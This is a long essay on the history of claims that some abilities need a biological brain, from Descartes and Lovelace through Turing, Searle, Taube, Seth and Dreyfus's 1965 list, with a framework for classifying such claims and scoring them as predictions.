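# Claims that only biological brains could do something: the record, and how to weigh such claims today

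## What has been said to need a brain, and on what grounds

For nearly four centuries, philosophers, physicians and scientists have argued that the human mind has some ability no machine could have. The first ability they named was conversation. After electronic computers appeared in the 1940s, critics added chess, translation, recognizing objects, common sense, mathematical insight and skilled use of the hands. They have disagreed about what machines lack: a soul, living nerve tissue, a body, feelings, or merely the right program. Computers can now do many of these things, though some of the claims have held up, and anyone who hears such a claim today can compare it with this long record. The computers discussed here are digital, meaning that they store symbols and change them step by step, following instructions that are also stored.

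### From the soul to the nerves

René Descartes set the terms of the argument in his *Discourse on Method* (1637). He regarded animal and human bodies as machines made by God, and he saw no way to tell a well-made mechanical monkey from a real one, but he proposed two tests that would always expose a mechanical human. The first was conversation. A machine might utter words, and might even cry out when touched in a particular spot, but it could not arrange words in ever new ways to respond to the meaning of whatever people said in its presence, as even the dullest human being can. The second was action across all the situations of life. A machine might do some things better than people do, as a clock keeps better time, but it would fail at others because each of its parts serves one particular action, whereas reason is a "universal instrument".

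Both tests assume that every fitting response needs its own arrangement of parts, so a machine that could respond fittingly on all occasions would need more parts than any real machine could have. Descartes called such a machine "morally impossible". Abramson (2011), in *Descartes' influence on Turing*, interprets this phrase using Descartes's own explanation of the related term "morally certain", which describes something certain enough for ordinary life, as people who have never visited Rome are certain that it is a town in Italy. On that reading, Descartes was very confident that no such machine could exist, but he did not think he had ruled it out absolutely.

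Descartes did not think that conversation needs a brain. He considered the brain part of the body's machinery. Because monkeys and parrots have brains but cannot converse, he concluded that people also have a rational soul, which no arrangement of matter can produce and which God must create separately. Writers who kept his tests but gave up the soul put the brain or the body in its place.

Two centuries after Descartes, Charles Babbage, a Cambridge mathematician, designed the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that would take its instructions from punched cards. He never finished it. *Sketch of the Analytical Engine invented by Charles Babbage, Esq* (1843) explained the design to English readers. Luigi Menabrea, an Italian military engineer, wrote the article, and Ada Lovelace translated it and added long notes. In the last note she wrote that the engine "has no pretensions whatever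 to originate anything" and can do "whatever we know how to order it to perform".

Those words have long been used as an argument against thinking machines, usually without their context. Lovelace began the same note by warning that people tend first to overrate a remarkable new thing and then, in reaction, to undervalue it. In an earlier note she supposed that the engine might compose "elaborate and scientific pieces of music" if the relations between pitched sounds could be put in a form it could operate on. Her remark was about one design and where the ideas behind its output came from, and she set no narrow limit on what it could produce.

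The physicist Douglas Hartree revived the remark in 1949. He disliked the newspapers' phrase "electronic brain" because he thought the designer and the operator did all the thinking beforehand. Yet Gonçalves, in *Can machines think?*, quotes another passage in which Hartree called it a "stimulating and exciting question" whether engineers could build equipment that learns. Hartree said only that the machines of the time did not seem able to do so.

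The biological version of the argument came from Geoffrey Jefferson, professor of neurosurgery at Manchester, where engineers had recently started up one of the first computers to store its own program. *The mind of mechanical man* (Jefferson, 1949) is the text of a lecture he gave that June to the Royal College of Surgeons in London. He would not agree that a machine equals a brain until one could write a sonnet or a concerto "because of thoughts and emotions felt", and know that it had written it. He also said that no mechanism could feel pleasure at its successes or grief when its valves fuse.

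Jefferson retold Descartes's two tests with approval, but he was a materialist. He replaced the soul with the "extreme variety, flexibility, and complexity of nervous mechanisms", which he thought physicists underestimated. He also cited hormones. He said a mechanical tortoise of the kind that the physiologist Grey Walter had designed might fool a credulous visitor, but another tortoise would find it "a puzzling companion and a disappointing mate".

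Abramson finds an inconsistency here. For most of the lecture Jefferson maintained that no computer could pass the conversation test, but in the passage on the sonnet he implied that a computer might write one and still not count, because it lacked feeling. A person can believe both things, but evidence bears on them differently. A machine that writes a good sonnet refutes the prediction that no machine could, but doesn't affect the doubt about feeling. A critic who raises that doubt only after the sonnet has been written has replaced the failed prediction with a different objection. In a 1960 postscript Jefferson described his lecture as "a protest against jumping to conclusions", which is much more modest than a proof that the conclusions were false.

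### Turing's list of disabilities

The mathematician Alan Turing, who had introduced the idea of a universal computing machine in 1936, was by then working on the Manchester computer. His first answer to Jefferson appeared in *The Times* within two days. Gonçalves reports that Turing saw no reason why a machine should not enter any field the human intellect covers and "eventually compete on equal terms".

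Turing (1950) gave his full answer the next year in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*. He replaced the question of whether machines can think with a game in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with hidden players and a machine tries to pass for a person. He then worked through the objections. Under "arguments from various disabilities" he grouped those which grant that machines may do everything mentioned so far but insist that no one will ever make one do X. The examples of X he listed included being kind or beautiful, seeing a joke, knowing right from wrong, learning from experience, falling in love, making mistakes, enjoying strawberries and cream, using words properly, and doing something really new.

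Turing observed that people usually offered no support for these statements, and suggested that they were generalizing from the machines they had seen. A man sees thousands of machines in his lifetime, all of them ugly, each built for one narrow job and useless for even a slightly different one, and he concludes that machines must be like that. Turing compared this to English children deciding that everybody speaks English and that it is silly to learn French. He had already written in 1948 that the limited machinery in use until about 1940 had "encouraged the belief" that machines could do only straightforward or repetitive jobs, a sentence that *Machines will think* (Gonçalves, 2020) takes as an epigraph.

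The man's sample did not include the universal machine. Turing explained that one digital computer, with enough storage and speed and a suitable program, can imitate any machine that moves between distinct states. This defeats Descartes's argument from the number of parts a machine would need, because a computer needs only a new table of instructions for each new action. The number of situations it can tell apart also grows exponentially with its storage. The Manchester computer held about 165,000 binary digits, so it had about 2^165,000 possible states, a number roughly fifty thousand digits long. Turing thought that complaining a machine cannot show much diversity of behaviour was just a way of saying that it cannot have much storage.

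The diagnosis is a persuasive account of why people made these claims, but it does not settle whether the claims were true. People can hold a true belief for a bad reason, and Turing conceded that he had no very convincing positive arguments of his own. He thought that only an experiment at the end of the century would give his view satisfactory support. He forecast that by about 2000 an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying the machine correctly after five minutes of questions. People who are optimistic about machines can also generalise too far from the cases they happen to have seen. Someone who has watched computers overtake people at a dozen tasks, and infers that they will do so at every task, is reasoning much as the man in Turing's story did, though from better cases.

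The items on the list also differ in kind. An observer could check whether a machine can "learn from experience", but not, or not in the same way, whether it can "enjoy strawberries and cream". Turing suspected that many of these criticisms were the argument from consciousness in disguise, because a critic who heard how a machine could do one of these things would reply that the method was "really rather base".

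### Five kinds of claim

In October 1949, a few months after Jefferson's lecture, several of the people involved met in the philosophy department at Manchester. Rough notes of the discussion survive as *The Mind and the Computing Machine*, by Turing and others. Jefferson accepted that breathing is mechanical but not that the mind is. The philosopher Dorothy Emmet thought the vital difference was that a machine is not conscious. Michael Polanyi, a chemist who had turned to philosophy, argued that we can fully specify a machine but not a mind. Turing replied that the mind only seems unspecifiable because nobody has specified it yet, and that nobody could work out the program of even quite a simple machine by studying it from outside. The mathematician Max Newman held that logic could not decide the matter and that people would have to investigate it by experiment.

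An experiment that would embarrass Jefferson need not trouble Emmet at all. It therefore helps to separate the objections by what they assert:

- A *substrate claim* is a claim that a capability needs living neurons, or some other physical process that a digital computer lacks. Jefferson made one when he argued that no computer could converse like a person because nervous tissue is too complex.
- A *body claim* is a claim that a capability needs a body that senses and acts in the world. Turing himself came close to one in 1948, when he wrote that learning languages seemed to depend "rather too much on sense organs and locomotion to be feasible" for a machine.
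- A *method claim* is a claim that programs of a particular kind cannot do something, which leaves open that other programs can. Polanyi's later remark that a machine can perform an art only so far as someone can specify its rules is a method claim about programs that follow specified rules.
- A *date claim* is a claim that machines will not reach a capability before a stated time. One example is the report, in Distillations' *Thinking Machines*, a magazine article from the mid-2010s, that most programmers in the field thought a machine able to learn any task was centuries away at best.
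- A *meaning claim* is a claim that a machine may perform a task but will not understand it or be conscious of it. The philosopher John Searle made the best-known one in 1980, with his story of a man who answers questions in Chinese from a rule book and knows no Chinese.

A single event can refute some of these claims but not others. If a computer without a body translates as well as a professional, then translation at that level does not require neurons or a body, but whether the computer understands what it translates remains as open as before. MacKay's *From Mechanism to Mind* was early in making the general point that an artificial mechanism can in principle pass any test of mind that consists in doing something, but that passing does not guarantee it has a mind.

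### Written rules, search and neural networks

Method claims cause the most trouble, because their authors often wrote "computers" or "machines" when their evidence came from one way of programming them.

Until the 1980s, the dominant approach was symbolic AI, in which programs use explicit rules and symbols written by people. The programmer finds out how a person does a job and turns the answer into instructions. In 1956, Allen Newell, Herbert Simon and Cliff Shaw presented the Logic Theorist, a program that constructed mathematical proofs. The drawback of this approach is that somebody has to write down everything about the world that the program needs. According to Distillations, language proved the hardest thing to write down.

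Symbolic programs often use search, which means generating the possible steps, following each one to its consequences, scoring the results and taking the best. A person guessing a neighbour's four-digit passcode might start with a year of birth, while a program that searches by brute force starts at 0000 and tries all ten thousand possibilities. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue examined about 200 million moves a second and scored them with a system that drew on a grandmaster's knowledge. Search suits problems with a definite list of permitted steps and a way to tell a good outcome from a bad one. Chess has both, but conversation has no definite list of permitted steps.

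A neural network is a program whose behaviour comes from many numerical weights, adjusted by training on data, rather than from written rules. Each unit in the network, loosely modelled on a nerve cell, multiplies its inputs by its weights, adds them up and passes on a result. To train a network to recognise cats, programmers feed it labelled photographs. After each batch, a procedure measures the error and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces it. After enough of these shifts, the network can sort photographs it was not trained on, although nobody has written down what a cat looks like. Today's chatbots are neural networks trained mainly on text.

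Turing had already proposed training a machine, though not by this method. He estimated that writing a program for his game by hand, at his own rate of a thousand digits a day, would take sixty people fifty years. He suggested instead building a simple "child machine" and educating it, partly by rewards and punishments, and he expected that its teacher would "often be very largely ignorant" of what was going on inside.

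A neural network still runs on a digital computer that follows its instructions exactly. Those instructions cover how to multiply, add and change the weights, but contain nothing about cats. Turing drew a similar distinction when he discussed the objection that no set of rules can cover every situation a person may meet, such as a traffic light that shows red and green at once. He agreed that nobody could write such rules of conduct, but argued that laws could still govern what people do, and that people could still be machines of some kind.

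If Polanyi was right that nobody can specify what a mind does, he found a serious limit on symbolic AI. To extend that limit to neural networks, he would also have had to argue that training cannot produce what programmers cannot write. A claim that silicon itself is the obstacle already covers neural networks, search and written rules, since they all run on it. This distinction matters a good deal for the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who in 1965 looked at the programs of that time and listed what digital computers could not do.

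To judge a claim that some ability needs a living brain, a forecaster wants to know how earlier claims of the same kind turned out, so the claims must be sorted before they are counted. The forecaster also wants to know how quickly earlier claims were proved wrong, but that can mislead. Descartes's claim about conversation stood for three centuries largely because nobody had a machine that could attempt it, so its long survival is poor evidence that it was sound. The reasons given for the claims are the most useful of all. If a claim failed because its author had only one kind of program in mind, its failure is rather weak evidence against a claim that rests on something every digital computer lacks.

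## Stating a claim so that it can be scored

The sentences that people quote as failed claims about machines are usually short, and a short sentence rarely settles whether its author was wrong. Anyone who wants to score a claim should go back to the original text, read the passages on either side of the famous words, and write down five things:

- the capability the author denied to machines;
- the human standard, which might be a child, an average adult or a world champion;
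- the kind of machine the author excluded, whether all machines, all digital computers or only programs of one type;
- the date, if the author gave one;
- the argument.

Turing's forecast about his imitation game was a prediction of success, but it shows what a complete entry looks like. The capability was passing for a person in typed conversation. The standard was that an average interrogator would make the right identification at most 70 per cent of the time after five minutes of questioning. The machine was a digital computer with storage for about a billion binary digits, and the date was about 2000. The argument was that the remaining problem was mainly one of programming. No program met the standard by 2000, so the forecast was wrong about the date, though without a date it would look a good deal better today.

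Sceptics have mostly been less careful about stating a standard. Descartes did give a human one, since he thought even the dullest people can converse. The people Turing was answering gave none, and didn't say, for example, how well a machine would have to understand a joke. When a claim comes without a standard, the forecaster has to infer one from the author's argument and examples, and should note that the choice was their own.

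The next step is to decide what result would refute the claim before finding out what happened. Once people know how things turned out, they find it hard to believe that events could have gone otherwise, and they misremember their own past predictions as correct (Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2014, *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*). A few writers did commit themselves in advance. A declassified US National Security Agency report from about 1964, posted by Ptak (2011), a bookseller who blogs about the history of science, predicted that the rules of chess would have to ban mechanical aids once chess machines had succeeded. Anyone can check the rules, which now include such a ban.

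### Four verdicts

Each claim then gets one of four verdicts:

- *Failed*: a machine of the kind the author excluded has met the standard. An optimist's date claim fails when the date passes and no machine has met it.
- *Failed but right about the methods of its day*: a machine has met the standard, but only by a method the author had not considered, and the programs the author did consider fell short for the reason the author gave.
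- *Standing so far*: people could observe the refuting result, and nobody has yet.
- *Not testable*: nothing a machine did would count against the claim.

A sympathetic reader can easily abuse the verdict "failed but right about the methods of its day" by saying that the author only meant the machines of the time. Both parts of the verdict have to be true, and the claim still counts as failed, with the credit going to its argument. "Standing so far" can also make a claim look stronger than it is, since the claim may stand only because nobody has seriously tried to make machines do the thing.

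Some sentences contain two claims, which need separate verdicts. In Jefferson's demand for a sonnet, for example, only the part about feeling is a meaning claim.

### Getting a prediction out of a philosophical argument

Many of the best-known arguments against thinking machines contain no forecast. Armstrong and colleagues deal with them by counting as a prediction any falsifiable statement about future AI, meaning one that would lead people who believe it to expect different events from people who don't. By this definition, a statement that something is impossible is also a prediction, just as the law of conservation of energy is a prediction that no perpetual motion machine will ever work.

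They sort predictions into four types. Timelines and outcomes are predictions of when something will happen. Scenarios are predictions of what will follow if certain conditions hold, for example that cheap, easily copied human-level AI would cause mass unemployment. Plans are predictions that a particular approach, such as scanning a brain and simulating the scan, will work if somebody tries it. "Issues and metastatements" are claims about problems that some or all approaches face, including impossibility. Most substrate, body and method claims belong in the last group, while date claims are timelines.

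They also record how the predictor reached the conclusion: from a model of causes, a trend whose causes nobody understands, a comparison with similar cases, philosophical argument, or expert or non-expert judgement. This shows what a reader has to trust. If only the author's judgement fills a gap in an argument, a reader with no reason to trust that judgement has no reason to accept the conclusion.

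To extract a prediction, they look for the most reasonable falsifiable version of the argument. If there is none, they look for one in the intuitions that make the argument attractive. The prediction is often much weaker than the original argument. One of their examples is Bruce Edmonds, who used a mathematical result to show that no intelligence can outperform all others in every circumstance. This does not rule out a program that does better than any human in every situation a human will ever meet. In the same way, they reduce the philosopher John Lucas's argument from Gödel's theorem to the prediction that self-reference will be a problem for advanced AI.

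Armstrong and colleagues accept that an author may disown the prediction they extract. That is reasonable for their purpose of getting something useful out of a large philosophical literature. For scoring, though, the extracted prediction needs a separate entry from the author's own claim, because its failure may not refute that claim.

### Searle's Chinese Room

*Minds, Brains, and Programs* (Searle, 1980) discusses a program by Roger Schank's group at Yale that answered questions about simple stories. In one story, a customer gets a burnt hamburger and storms out of the restaurant without paying. Asked whether he ate it, the program could answer that he did not, although this was not stated in the story, because Schank's group had given it information about what usually happens in restaurants. Searle objected to what he called strong AI, the view that a computer with the right program literally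 understands, but not to using such programs as tools for studying the mind.

Searle imagined himself shut in a room with three bundles of text in Chinese, a language he cannot read, and a rule book in English. The rules let him match characters by shape alone and tell him which ones to hand back. The people outside think of the bundles as background knowledge, a story and some questions, and of what he hands back as answers. Eventually the rules become so good, and he follows them so quickly, that nobody outside could tell his replies from a native speaker's. Yet he understands none of the Chinese. Since he has done everything a computer running the program does, Searle concluded that running a program cannot be enough for understanding.

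One common answer to Searle's Chinese room argument, which he called the systems reply, is that the man is only part of a larger system, and that the whole system of man, rule book and scratch paper understands Chinese. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rules, do all the work in his head and leave the room, and still not understand a word. Defenders of the reply can say that the man's head would then contain a second system that does understand. No observation could decide between the two sides, because they agree about every answer the man gives.

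Searle's Chinese Room argument sets no limit on what computers can do, because it assumes from the start that the computer converses in flawless Chinese. His physical reason for his conclusion was that only brains, and machines with causal powers equal to a brain's, could think, but he applied it to understanding, not to performance. The Chinese Room is therefore a meaning claim, and the verdict is "not testable".

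Armstrong and colleagues nonetheless extracted three predictions from the paper and the intuitions behind it:

- Philosophical progress on the gap between manipulating symbols and grasping their meaning may help people design better AI.
- Advocates of symbolic AI wrongly credit simple symbol-manipulating programs with understanding, and their approach will not succeed.
- Other things being equal, an AI project that uses brain-like components is more likely to succeed than one that copies the functions of the mind.

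In 2014 they judged the predictions about meaning and symbolic AI correct, citing the field's move away from symbolic programs. They thought it was too early to judge the prediction about brain-like components.

The prediction about symbolic AI still looks correct. The programs that now converse fluently are neural networks trained on text, and no program made of hand-written rules has matched them. This supports Searle only to a limited extent, because he said his argument applied to any simulation of human mental abilities on a Turing machine, the abstract model on which digital computers are based. In his view, the neural networks that succeeded understand no more than the symbolic programs that failed.

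The prediction about meaning deserves less credit than Armstrong and colleagues gave it. Its wording, "may help", rules out almost nothing, and giving up symbolic programs is not the same as making philosophical progress. Most of the gains came from larger networks and more text, without an agreed theory of how symbols come to mean things. It is hard to name a result that would have refuted the prediction, so "not testable" is the fairer verdict.

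The prediction about brain-like components has done badly. Armstrong and colleagues derived it by imagining two teams racing to pass Turing's test, one programming ordinary computers and the other building with brain tissue or something like it. Klatzmann and Doerig write in *What biology can, and cannot, tell us about conscious AI* (2026) that AI systems now arguably pass that test. Those systems run on silicon, as the neuroscientist Anil Seth points out in *The Mythology Of Conscious AI*. Engineers have also built neuromorphic computers, which copy finer details of nerve cells such as the timing of their signals, but none of these can converse comparably well.

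Someone who shares Searle's intuition can't defend the claim by saying that artificial neural networks are brain-like, since the networks are programs on ordinary digital computers. A better defense is that other things were not equal, because the conventional team had far more money and many more people. That leaves some doubt about who would have won a fair race, but "failed" is still the best verdict.

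To get this prediction, Armstrong and colleagues had to add the assumption that understanding is harder to simulate without having it. Events have counted against that assumption. Searle did not assume this, and the man in his Chinese room simulates understanding perfectly.

### Chess and football

Mortimer Taube's best-known remark looks like a failed forecast. In 1960 he wrote of machines, "They cannot play chess any more than they can play football," and computers later beat the best human chess players. Taube knew something about machines that process information. *Mortimer Taube's Critique of AI* (Bardi, 2024) describes him as a philosopher by training who went into library science and developed coordinate indexing, a forerunner of modern information retrieval.

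The sentences before the remark change its meaning. Taube was writing about the emptiness of a line on the chessboard, which a rook needs in order to move along it. A human player sees that the line is empty. Taube accepted that a computer could calculate this, but he held that calculating it is not the same as seeing it, and that much of the enjoyment of chess comes from the seeing. He concluded that machines do not play games in the ordinary sense of "game".

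So he denied that machines could play chess in a sense that includes a certain kind of experience. He gave no human standard and no date, and he did not say that a machine would lose. No number of victories could refute him, so the remark is a meaning claim and "not testable". It often appears on lists of failed forecasts but does not belong there, and at least one person who listed it later marked the entry as a mistake.

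Taube may still have been wrong. A woman blind from birth can learn chess, and few people would say she isn't really playing, so seeing the board cannot be essential to the game. But this objection depends on what we mean by "playing", and it was just as good in 1960, before any computer could beat a strong player.

Taube's book *Computers and Common Sense*, published the next year, contains a complaint that is easier to test. Bardi reports that Taube criticised the General Problem Solver, a program by Newell and Simon, because its abstract rules worked in controlled settings but had little to do with how people use context to solve problems. That is a method claim about symbolic programs, and the General Problem Solver never became general. Taube also complained that scientists were accepting explanations merely because nothing ruled them out. That objection also applies to his own remark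 about chess.

### Consciousness and living matter

The most debated meaning claims today concern consciousness. Seth defends biological naturalism, a name he takes from Searle. In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, he defines it as the view that only living systems are conscious, though perhaps not all of them are. He does not insist that a conscious system be carbon-based, but he thinks a conscious AI would have to be alive in some relevant sense.

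Seth argues that software can run unchanged on different hardware, while nobody can separate what a brain does from what it is made of. For example, some neurons seem to fire to clear waste produced by their own metabolism, so a perfect silicon replacement would need a metabolism too. Living cells also continually rebuild themselves, and Seth connects this with the way brains predict and regulate the state of the body, which he thinks underlies experiences such as mood. He also points out that a simulated rainstorm makes nothing wet. A simulated brain would be conscious only if consciousness is a kind of computation, which is the point in dispute.

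None of this limits what AI can do. Seth defines intelligence by what a system can do and consciousness by whether being that system feels like anything, and he says Turing's test measures only intelligence. He expects AI to get smarter. He also says he has no conclusive argument, that his view is a minority one, and that there is no definitive test for consciousness in AI. As a claim about machine performance, biological naturalism therefore gets the verdict "not testable", and a forecaster should not count each new AI achievement as evidence against it.

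According to Klatzmann and Doerig, whether any other evidence could bear on the claim that consciousness requires biology depends on the version of the claim. In the version they call Type A, a machine could process information exactly as a brain does and still not be conscious, because it is not biological. They argue that no experiment could support this version, because all experiments on consciousness ultimately depend on what people report or how they behave. Suppose surgeons replace part of a patient's brain with a chip that does the same processing. The patient behaves as before and insists on being conscious, but a believer in Type A has to accept that the experience may be gone. Surgeons have already produced simple visual experiences in a blind patient by implanting electrodes in the visual cortex, but we know about those experiences only because the patient reported them.

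In Type B, biology matters because it makes possible some processing that machines cannot reproduce. Scientists can test this, but its defenders have to show both that a feature is unique to living things and that consciousness depends on it. Klatzmann and Doerig find proposals that partly support one or the other. For instance, researchers have linked consciousness to the way neurons combine signals in their branches, but have not shown that a machine could not combine signals in the same way. In *Defining Biological Naturalism*, Kleiner similarly argues that most of the properties Seth discusses may not be unique to living systems.

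Klatzmann and Doerig do not assign authors to the two types. Seth is hard to place because he leaves open whether the properties that matter are intrinsic to living material or depend on what its parts do at a finer scale. He is closer to Type B, since he argues that no silicon part could perfectly replace a neuron, whereas on a Type A view such a replacement could do the same processing. Klatzmann and Doerig acknowledge a limit to the argument against Type A, which is that a claim nobody can test may still be true. If the patient's reports cannot show that experience has gone, they also cannot prove to a determined doubter that it remains.

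One could apply the method of Armstrong and colleagues to Seth. He notes that current AI is weak at some abilities that seem closely tied to consciousness in people, such as learning from little data and generalising quickly to new situations. One could extract the prediction that AI on ordinary chips will stay weak at them. Seth would probably reject this prediction, because he thinks engineers could build such functions in ways that do not produce consciousness. If machines master these abilities, the prediction will fail, but that will not count against biological naturalism.

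Predictions of conscious machines are also hard to score. Caviola and Saad (2025), in *Futures with Digital Minds*, surveyed 67 people with relevant expertise. Their median estimates were a 90 per cent chance that computers with subjective experience are possible in principle and a 20 per cent chance that someone will have created one by 2030. Caviola and Saad warn that their sample probably contains too many people who find the idea plausible. The second estimate has a date, but nobody will be able to score it in 2030 without an agreed test for subjective experience.

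### How scoring goes wrong

Taube's chess remark is an example of a sentence misread because people quote it without its context. A quotation may be misleading in this way if it comes without an argument, so that a reader cannot tell what kind of claim it was, or if it contains a familiar word, such as "play", "understand" or "originate", that the author may have used in a special sense. This error can hurt sceptics or help them, as it has helped those who quote Lovelace on originating.

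Authors also restate their own claims, usually in a weaker form. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus wrote in 1965 that the boundary of what computers could do might be near. When a reviewer read a later book of his as offering a proof of impossibility, Dreyfus protested in a letter to *The New York Review of Books* that he had explicitly denied this. Armstrong and colleagues think that later reinterpretations deserve no attention. It seems fairer to treat a restatement as a new claim with its own date and leave the verdict on the original unchanged. A paraphrase that rules out less than the original did is a warning sign that the claim has changed.

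Authors also grade their own predictions generously. In a 1999 book, the inventor Ray Kurzweil published a long list of predictions for 2009. Armstrong and colleagues split them into 172 statements and had nine volunteers judge them, allowing each two extra years to come true. The volunteers rated 42 per cent as true or weakly true and 46 per cent as false or weakly false, and could not classify the rest. Reviews that Kurzweil commissioned rated 102 of 108 predictions correct in one count and 127 of 147 in another. There is no reason to expect sceptics to grade themselves more strictly.

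A third mistake is to change the standard after a machine has met it. In what is called the "AI effect", people stop regarding an ability as a sign of intelligence once a machine has it. The journalist Fred Hapgood described something close to this in *The Atlantic* in 1974. According to the summary in Longform's *Computers Aren't So Smart, After All*, he thought that a task loses its value once it is automated, and that people prize whatever only humans can do, however easy it is. Turing had expected much the same reaction from his own critics.

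Critics can fairly reply that some of the standards were bad tests. In the 1950s it was natural to assume that whatever is hard for people is hard for machines. Computers could already do mathematics that only very able people had managed, and Armstrong and colleagues point out that nobody then had reason to suspect that parsing English would be much harder. A chess program that can do nothing else shows that chess was a bad test of general intelligence, and a critic who stops using it as one is learning from the result. But if the same critic also said that no machine would ever play good chess, that claim has still failed.

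The date of an objection helps show whether it corrects a flawed test or moves the standard. Searle questioned the adequacy of Turing's test in 1980, when no program was close to passing it, so he was not reacting to a machine's success. A critic who first raises the objection after a machine has passed may still be right, but needs to explain why the old standard was misleading and say what result would now count. If the critic drops one standard after another and will not name any result that would be enough, the claim has become "not testable", even if it was testable at first.

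## Dreyfus's 1965 list of what digital computers could not do

In the early 1960s Hubert Dreyfus taught courses at MIT on philosophical theories of knowledge and perception. His students told him that computers had made those theories obsolete, because Marvin Minsky's laboratory there was on the way to building a machine that could know and perceive. According to *Hubert Dreyfus* (Brey 2001), Dreyfus discussed computers with his brother Stuart, who worked for the RAND Corporation, a research organisation in California, and RAND hired Hubert to assess its own AI research, which Newell and Simon led. Newell and Simon objected to his report, but RAND released it anyway.

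In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965), Dreyfus went further than earlier sceptics by examining published accounts of real programs and then stating which tasks were out of reach and why. He found that research on game playing, problem solving and translation had succeeded quickly on easy cases and then stalled, and that work on pattern recognition had started late, had no easy successes, and had stalled too. Simon had predicted in 1957 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but in 1960 the program he had written with Newell and Shaw lost to a ten-year-old novice in 35 moves. The title compares the field to alchemists who got quicksilver out of what looked like dirt, then spent centuries trying to get gold out of lead.

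### Three abilities he called uniquely human

Much of Dreyfus's evidence came from Newell and Simon, who had compared records of their programs' steps with transcripts of people thinking aloud. Dreyfus thought the mismatches showed three things that people do and programs do not.

*Fringe consciousness* is awareness of things one is not attending to. People notice the ticking of a clock only when it stops, so they must already have been taking it in. One chess player began, "Again I notice that one of his pieces is not defended", and only then worked through possible moves. Dreyfus called the noticing "zeroing in" and the working through "counting out", and held that programs could only count out. Simon's side could reply that the player had counted unconsciously before he noticed the piece. Dreyfus asked why the player would then switch to slow, awkward, conscious counting instead of continuing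 unconsciously until the best move came to mind.

*Telling the essential from the accidental* means seeing which parts of a problem matter. A person solving a logic puzzle realised that he should have applied a rule to only one side of an expression, and went back to correct that step. Nothing in the General Problem Solver corresponded to this. A program could recheck all its past steps at every stage, but that would slow it down hopelessly, so it would need a way to pick out the steps worth rechecking. Newell, Shaw and Simon described a program that planned a proof by considering only the essential operations, but they had sorted the twelve operations into eight essential and four inessential themselves, before the program ran.

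*Ambiguity tolerance* is the ability to interpret words only as precisely as the situation requires. "Stand near me" can mean "press up against me" when a parent says it to a child in a crowd, and "stand a mile away" when one scientist says it to another at Los Alamos, the nuclear weapons laboratory. The listener understands without working out an exact distance. In discussing this ability, Dreyfus drew on the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, who had argued that fully automatic high-quality translation was unattainable.

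### A progression, a regress and a circle

Differences in method do not show that a program must do worse, and Dreyfus admitted that nobody could set a limit on how closely clever programming might approach human results. He therefore based his main argument on the form in which a digital computer must receive its data, as separate, unambiguous items. He argued that anyone who tried to put everyday situations into that form would run into one of three contradictions.

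Dreyfus's example of an *infinite progression* is betting on horses. A machine that knew each horse's age, jockey and past performance might do better than the average handicapper. But the horse may be allergic to goldenrod, or the jockey may just have had a fight with the owner, and either fact could decide the race. The machine would never finish examining every fact that might be relevant, but if it left some out, it would sometimes do worse than an intelligent person. Choosing extra facts at random wouldn't help, because the machine would need a complete list to choose from. Chess has such a list, since the rules settle every possible position, so Dreyfus thought the difficulty there was only practical.

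The *infinite regress* arises when a program has to decide what is essential in a problem that nobody has set out for it. A planning program could decide this only if it could already tell essential steps from inessential ones. It would have to get that ability from a higher planning program, which would need the same ability, and so on, unless a programmer intervened. Dreyfus thought people avoid the regress because they start from a vague sense that something is wrong, and often learn what they needed only when some action relieves that feeling.

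The *circle* comes from context, because the meaning of a word depends on the words around it, whose meanings depend on it in turn. Dreyfus found the same circle in chess, where two AI researchers had remarked casually that a programmer would first have to define "danger". Whether a piece is in danger depends on what attacks and defends it, who is ahead, who has the initiative and whether a forced mate is possible. But a player cannot judge some of those things without knowing which pieces are in danger. A programmer who cut the definition short would get a program that played crudely, and one who kept refining it would eventually get a program that looped and could not play at all. A human player defines danger only as far as the decision at hand requires.

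### Four areas of activity

Dreyfus used these arguments to divide intelligent activity into four areas and make a forecast for each. His table, shortened, looks like this:

| Area | What he put in it | Kind of program | Forecast for digital computers |
|---|---|---|---|
| I. Associationistic | Memory games, mazes solved by trial and error, word-by-word translation, reflex recognition of rigid patterns | Decision tree, list search | Programmable |
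| II. Non-formal | Riddles, loosely defined problems, translating a natural language, recognising varied and distorted patterns | None | "Totally intractable" |
| III. Simple formal | Nim, checkers (draughts), proofs in mathematics that a mechanical procedure can settle, reading a typed page | Fixed procedure, or a search of limited size | Programmable |
| IV. Complex formal | Chess, Go, complex combinatory problems, proofs in mathematics that no mechanical procedure can settle, complex patterns in noise | Search that uses rules of thumb to discard options | Programmable "to only a small extent" |

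Dreyfus wrote that important progress in Areas II and IV would have to wait for an entirely different sort of computer, "of which the only existing prototype is the little-understood human brain". Until then, he recommended that people and digital computers work together. He thought a chess player who found the interesting part of the board and left the counting to a machine would be a formidable opponent.

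Dreyfus thought engineers might one day build something that processed information as the brain does, perhaps with chemical solutions whose electrical properties varied from place to place, so he did not claim that only living tissue could be intelligent. He also conceded that a digital computer with enough memory and time could simulate any physical device, including the brain, by solving the equations that describe it. He dismissed this as useless in practice, because nobody knew the equations and solving even the simplest would take too long. His forecast is therefore a substrate claim, since he ruled out digital computers as such, but only a claim about what is practical. Most of his evidence for it concerned programs made of written rules.

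### Mac Hack and Papert's reply

In 1967 Seymour Papert, Minsky's colleague at MIT, arranged for Dreyfus to play Mac Hack, a chess program by Richard Greenblatt, and Dreyfus lost. The newsletter of a professional group for AI researchers reprinted the game, and its only comment was Dreyfus's remark that "no chess program can play even amateur chess". Dreyfus protested that the remark was a statement of fact about 1965, not a prediction.

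He was right about that sentence, which begins with "Still" in the original and ends a review of the programs that existed at the time. He never wrote that a computer would not beat him, but he did make forecasts about chess elsewhere in the paper. He wrote that there would always be games that people could win and machines could not, and he put chess in Area IV, where he said significant progress had to wait for a new kind of computer.

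In an angry draft memo, *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, Papert (1968) argued that Dreyfus faced a dilemma over Mac Hack. If the program counted as significant progress, Dreyfus's method of locating the limits of computers had already misled him. If it did not, those limits lay above the level at which most people play chess, and Dreyfus had no reason to call researchers deluded for aiming at ordinary human competence.

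Papert also answered the main arguments one by one. On the horses, he said that anyone who is not superhumanly well informed and quick-witted will also sometimes do worse than somebody else. Dreyfus had shown that machines would be fallible, as people are. Papert called this argument the fallacy of the superhuman human.

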